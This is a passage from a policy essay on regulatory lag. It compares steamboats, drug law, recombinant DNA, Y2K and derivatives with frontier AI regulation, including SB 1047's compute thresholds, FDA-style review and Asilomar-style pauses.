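| Recombinant DNA | July 1974, scientists' appeal | June 1976 | June 1976, for federally funded work | 2 years |
| Year 2000 fault in US banks | 1993, trade press article | October 1998 | October 1998 | 5 years |
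| Over-the-counter derivatives | May 1998, CFTC's questions | July 2010 | March 2013 | 15 years |

The 44 months between ChatGPT's release and enforceable EU duties on frontier developers would fall in the middle of this scale, between drugs and the year 2000 bug.

The choice of dates can change how the cases rank by speed. If we start from programmers' first warnings in the 1970s, the year 2000 case took more than 20 years, which looks almost as slow as the steamboat case. If we start from the German doctor's warning, the drug law took less than one year. The steamboat case took 47 years if we count only the central inspection service of 1871 as a rule that worked.

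### What the faster cases had in common

Six conditions might plausibly help a regulator catch up. The next table shows which were present in the first five years after each warning.

| Condition | Steamboats | Drugs | Recombinant DNA | Year 2000, banks | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Yes | Yes | No | No | Near miss |
| Draft rule ready | Only a narrow bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
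| Fixed deadline | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agency with clear power | No | Yes | Yes, through funding | Yes | Disputed |
| Few organisations to control | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Support from those affected | Little | Little | Yes | Mostly | No |

A visible disaster was neither necessary nor sufficient for action. Recombinant DNA and the year 2000 fault prompted action without one, while steamboats kept exploding for years without a new federal law. The explosions of 1824 and 1830 led to failed bills and a scientific study. Disasters seem to speed up existing proposals more reliably than they create new ones. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill when the Moselle blew up in 1838, and Congress had most of the technical rules on file in 1852. Kefauver's bill was also pending when thalidomide reached the newspapers, as reform bills were after Enron.

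Having few organisations to control could make a regulator's job easier or harder. NIH had to persuade only a small community that wanted its grants. A few large banks dominated the derivatives market, but they opposed regulation and, being few, could easily organise against it.

An agency with clear power is the condition that best separates the faster cases from the slower ones. The reason is easy to see, because such an agency can use old powers while legislators argue, as financial supervisors did over frontier AI in 2026. But the pattern could be a coincidence. With three fast cases and two slow ones, a condition assigned by coin tosses has a 1 in 32 chance of being present in every fast case and absent in every slow one. The chance that at least one of six such conditions would do so is

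1 − (31/32)⁶ ≈ 17%

Unlike coin tosses, real conditions aren't independent of one another. We also chose these six after reading the histories, which makes a coincidence even more likely. Five cases can suggest an explanation, but they are too few to establish a rule.

### Why famous cases mislead

Disasters are easier for historians to study because they produce inquiries, trials and newspaper reports, while a problem that officials fixed quietly may leave only a technical standard. Suppose that 100 technologies each prompt an early warning, and that authorities deal with 80 in time while 20 end in disaster. If historians write about 18 of the disasters and only 4 of the successes, 82% of the recorded cases will be disasters, although the true share is 20%, and a reader would conclude that regulators usually fail.

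The same bias affects explanations. If we look only at laws that followed disasters, disasters will seem to make legislators act. We also need to look at disasters after which nothing changed, such as the early steamboat explosions, and at laws that passed without a disaster. Congress may not respond to the size of a danger at all. Langlois and colleagues calculate that deaths from boiler explosions per mile travelled were of the same order as car deaths for most of the twentieth century. They follow the historian Louis Hunter in arguing that the shock of single disasters moved legislators more than total losses did.

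An agency's power may come from an earlier disaster. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* notes that Congress passed the 1938 drug law a year after a poisonous medicine killed patients. The FDA could keep thalidomide off the market in 1961 because of the law that followed those deaths, so measuring from 1959 makes American drug regulation look quicker than it was.

A list of slow regulators also omits those who acted too soon. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the law also applied to the light motor cars that arrived later, and Parliament did not repeal the flag requirement until 1896. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* says that commentators blame the law for Britain's loss of its early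 lead in cars. A rule like this would still score very well in the table of intervals, which measures how quickly regulators acted.

### Where frontier AI resembles these cases

The steamboat case resembles frontier AI most closely in how little people understood the technology. Engineers built boilers before they could explain why some burst, and AI developers build models whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Governments responded to both by paying for tests. The Franklin Institute's findings took more than a decade to become widely known. AISI publishes its findings online, but test results still help only if companies act on them.

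*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* compares the 1838 act with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and argues that both left crucial details for others to settle later. The comparison is only half right, because the 1838 act created no agency to settle them, whereas SB 1047 would have set up a board. Steamboat regulation could leave details open, but it needed someone competent to fill them in. The successful act of 1852 left a great deal to its inspectors' judgement.

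The same article is more convincing about technical thresholds. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost over $100 million. The article cites a projection that the cost of that much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, so equally powerful models would soon have fallen outside the law. Boilers were easier to regulate in this respect. Langlois and colleagues describe an engine design that had settled by the end of the 1830s, so a pressure limit written in 1852 stayed useful for years.

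Noema draws on drug history to argue for an agency that reviews AI before release. A weakness in that idea is that harm can occur during testing, before release. The American victims of thalidomide took it during trials, and the Hugging Face breach also happened during internal testing. An AI agency modelled on the FDA would therefore need authority over experiments as well as products. Its scientific task would also be harder than the FDA's, because a developer can update a model or give it new tools after approval, whereas a drug remains the same chemical.

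People who want to pause AI development often cite Asilomar. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* compares it with a 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a moratorium on AI. The leading developers did not stop. In 1974 most of the scientists depended on one public funder and had no products to sell, so a pause delayed their research by months. An AI developer that pauses alone may lose customers and investors, and no agency can make it pause by withholding a grant. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* adds that the Asilomar rules were for academic research and that standards for commercial products came later. AI companies are much closer to the commercial stage.

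A 2024 report from RAND, a research institute, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none is a perfect analogue. One difference it discusses is between physical and non-physical assets. An inspector can inspect a boiler or a laboratory on site, but anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it elsewhere. Agencies can still inspect the large data centres where developers train frontier models. They would have far more trouble with the freely available tools that attackers already use.

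The politics of derivatives look similar to those of AI. A few rich companies sold a complicated product that officials valued for economic reasons, and Congress limited a regulator before the harm was obvious. Federal attempts to block state AI laws could have a similar effect. But the derivatives industry largely opposed regulation in 1998, while some AI developers now ask for it, and AI agents had already caused publicised harm by 2026. A national AI law could also replace weaker state rules with stronger ones, so overriding state law would not necessarily repeat the 2000 act.

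Unlike the Y2K bug, attacks that use frontier AI have no date or repair that banks can know in advance, and attackers can adapt to banks' defences. A supervisor can set a deadline, as the ECB did for banks' action plans, but attackers won't wait for it. If few serious attacks succeed, people will probably argue about whether the preparation was necessary, as they did after Y2K. Supervisors can make that argument easier to settle this time because they hold dated plans from many similar banks. They could compare losses at banks that tested their recovery early with losses at banks that put it off.
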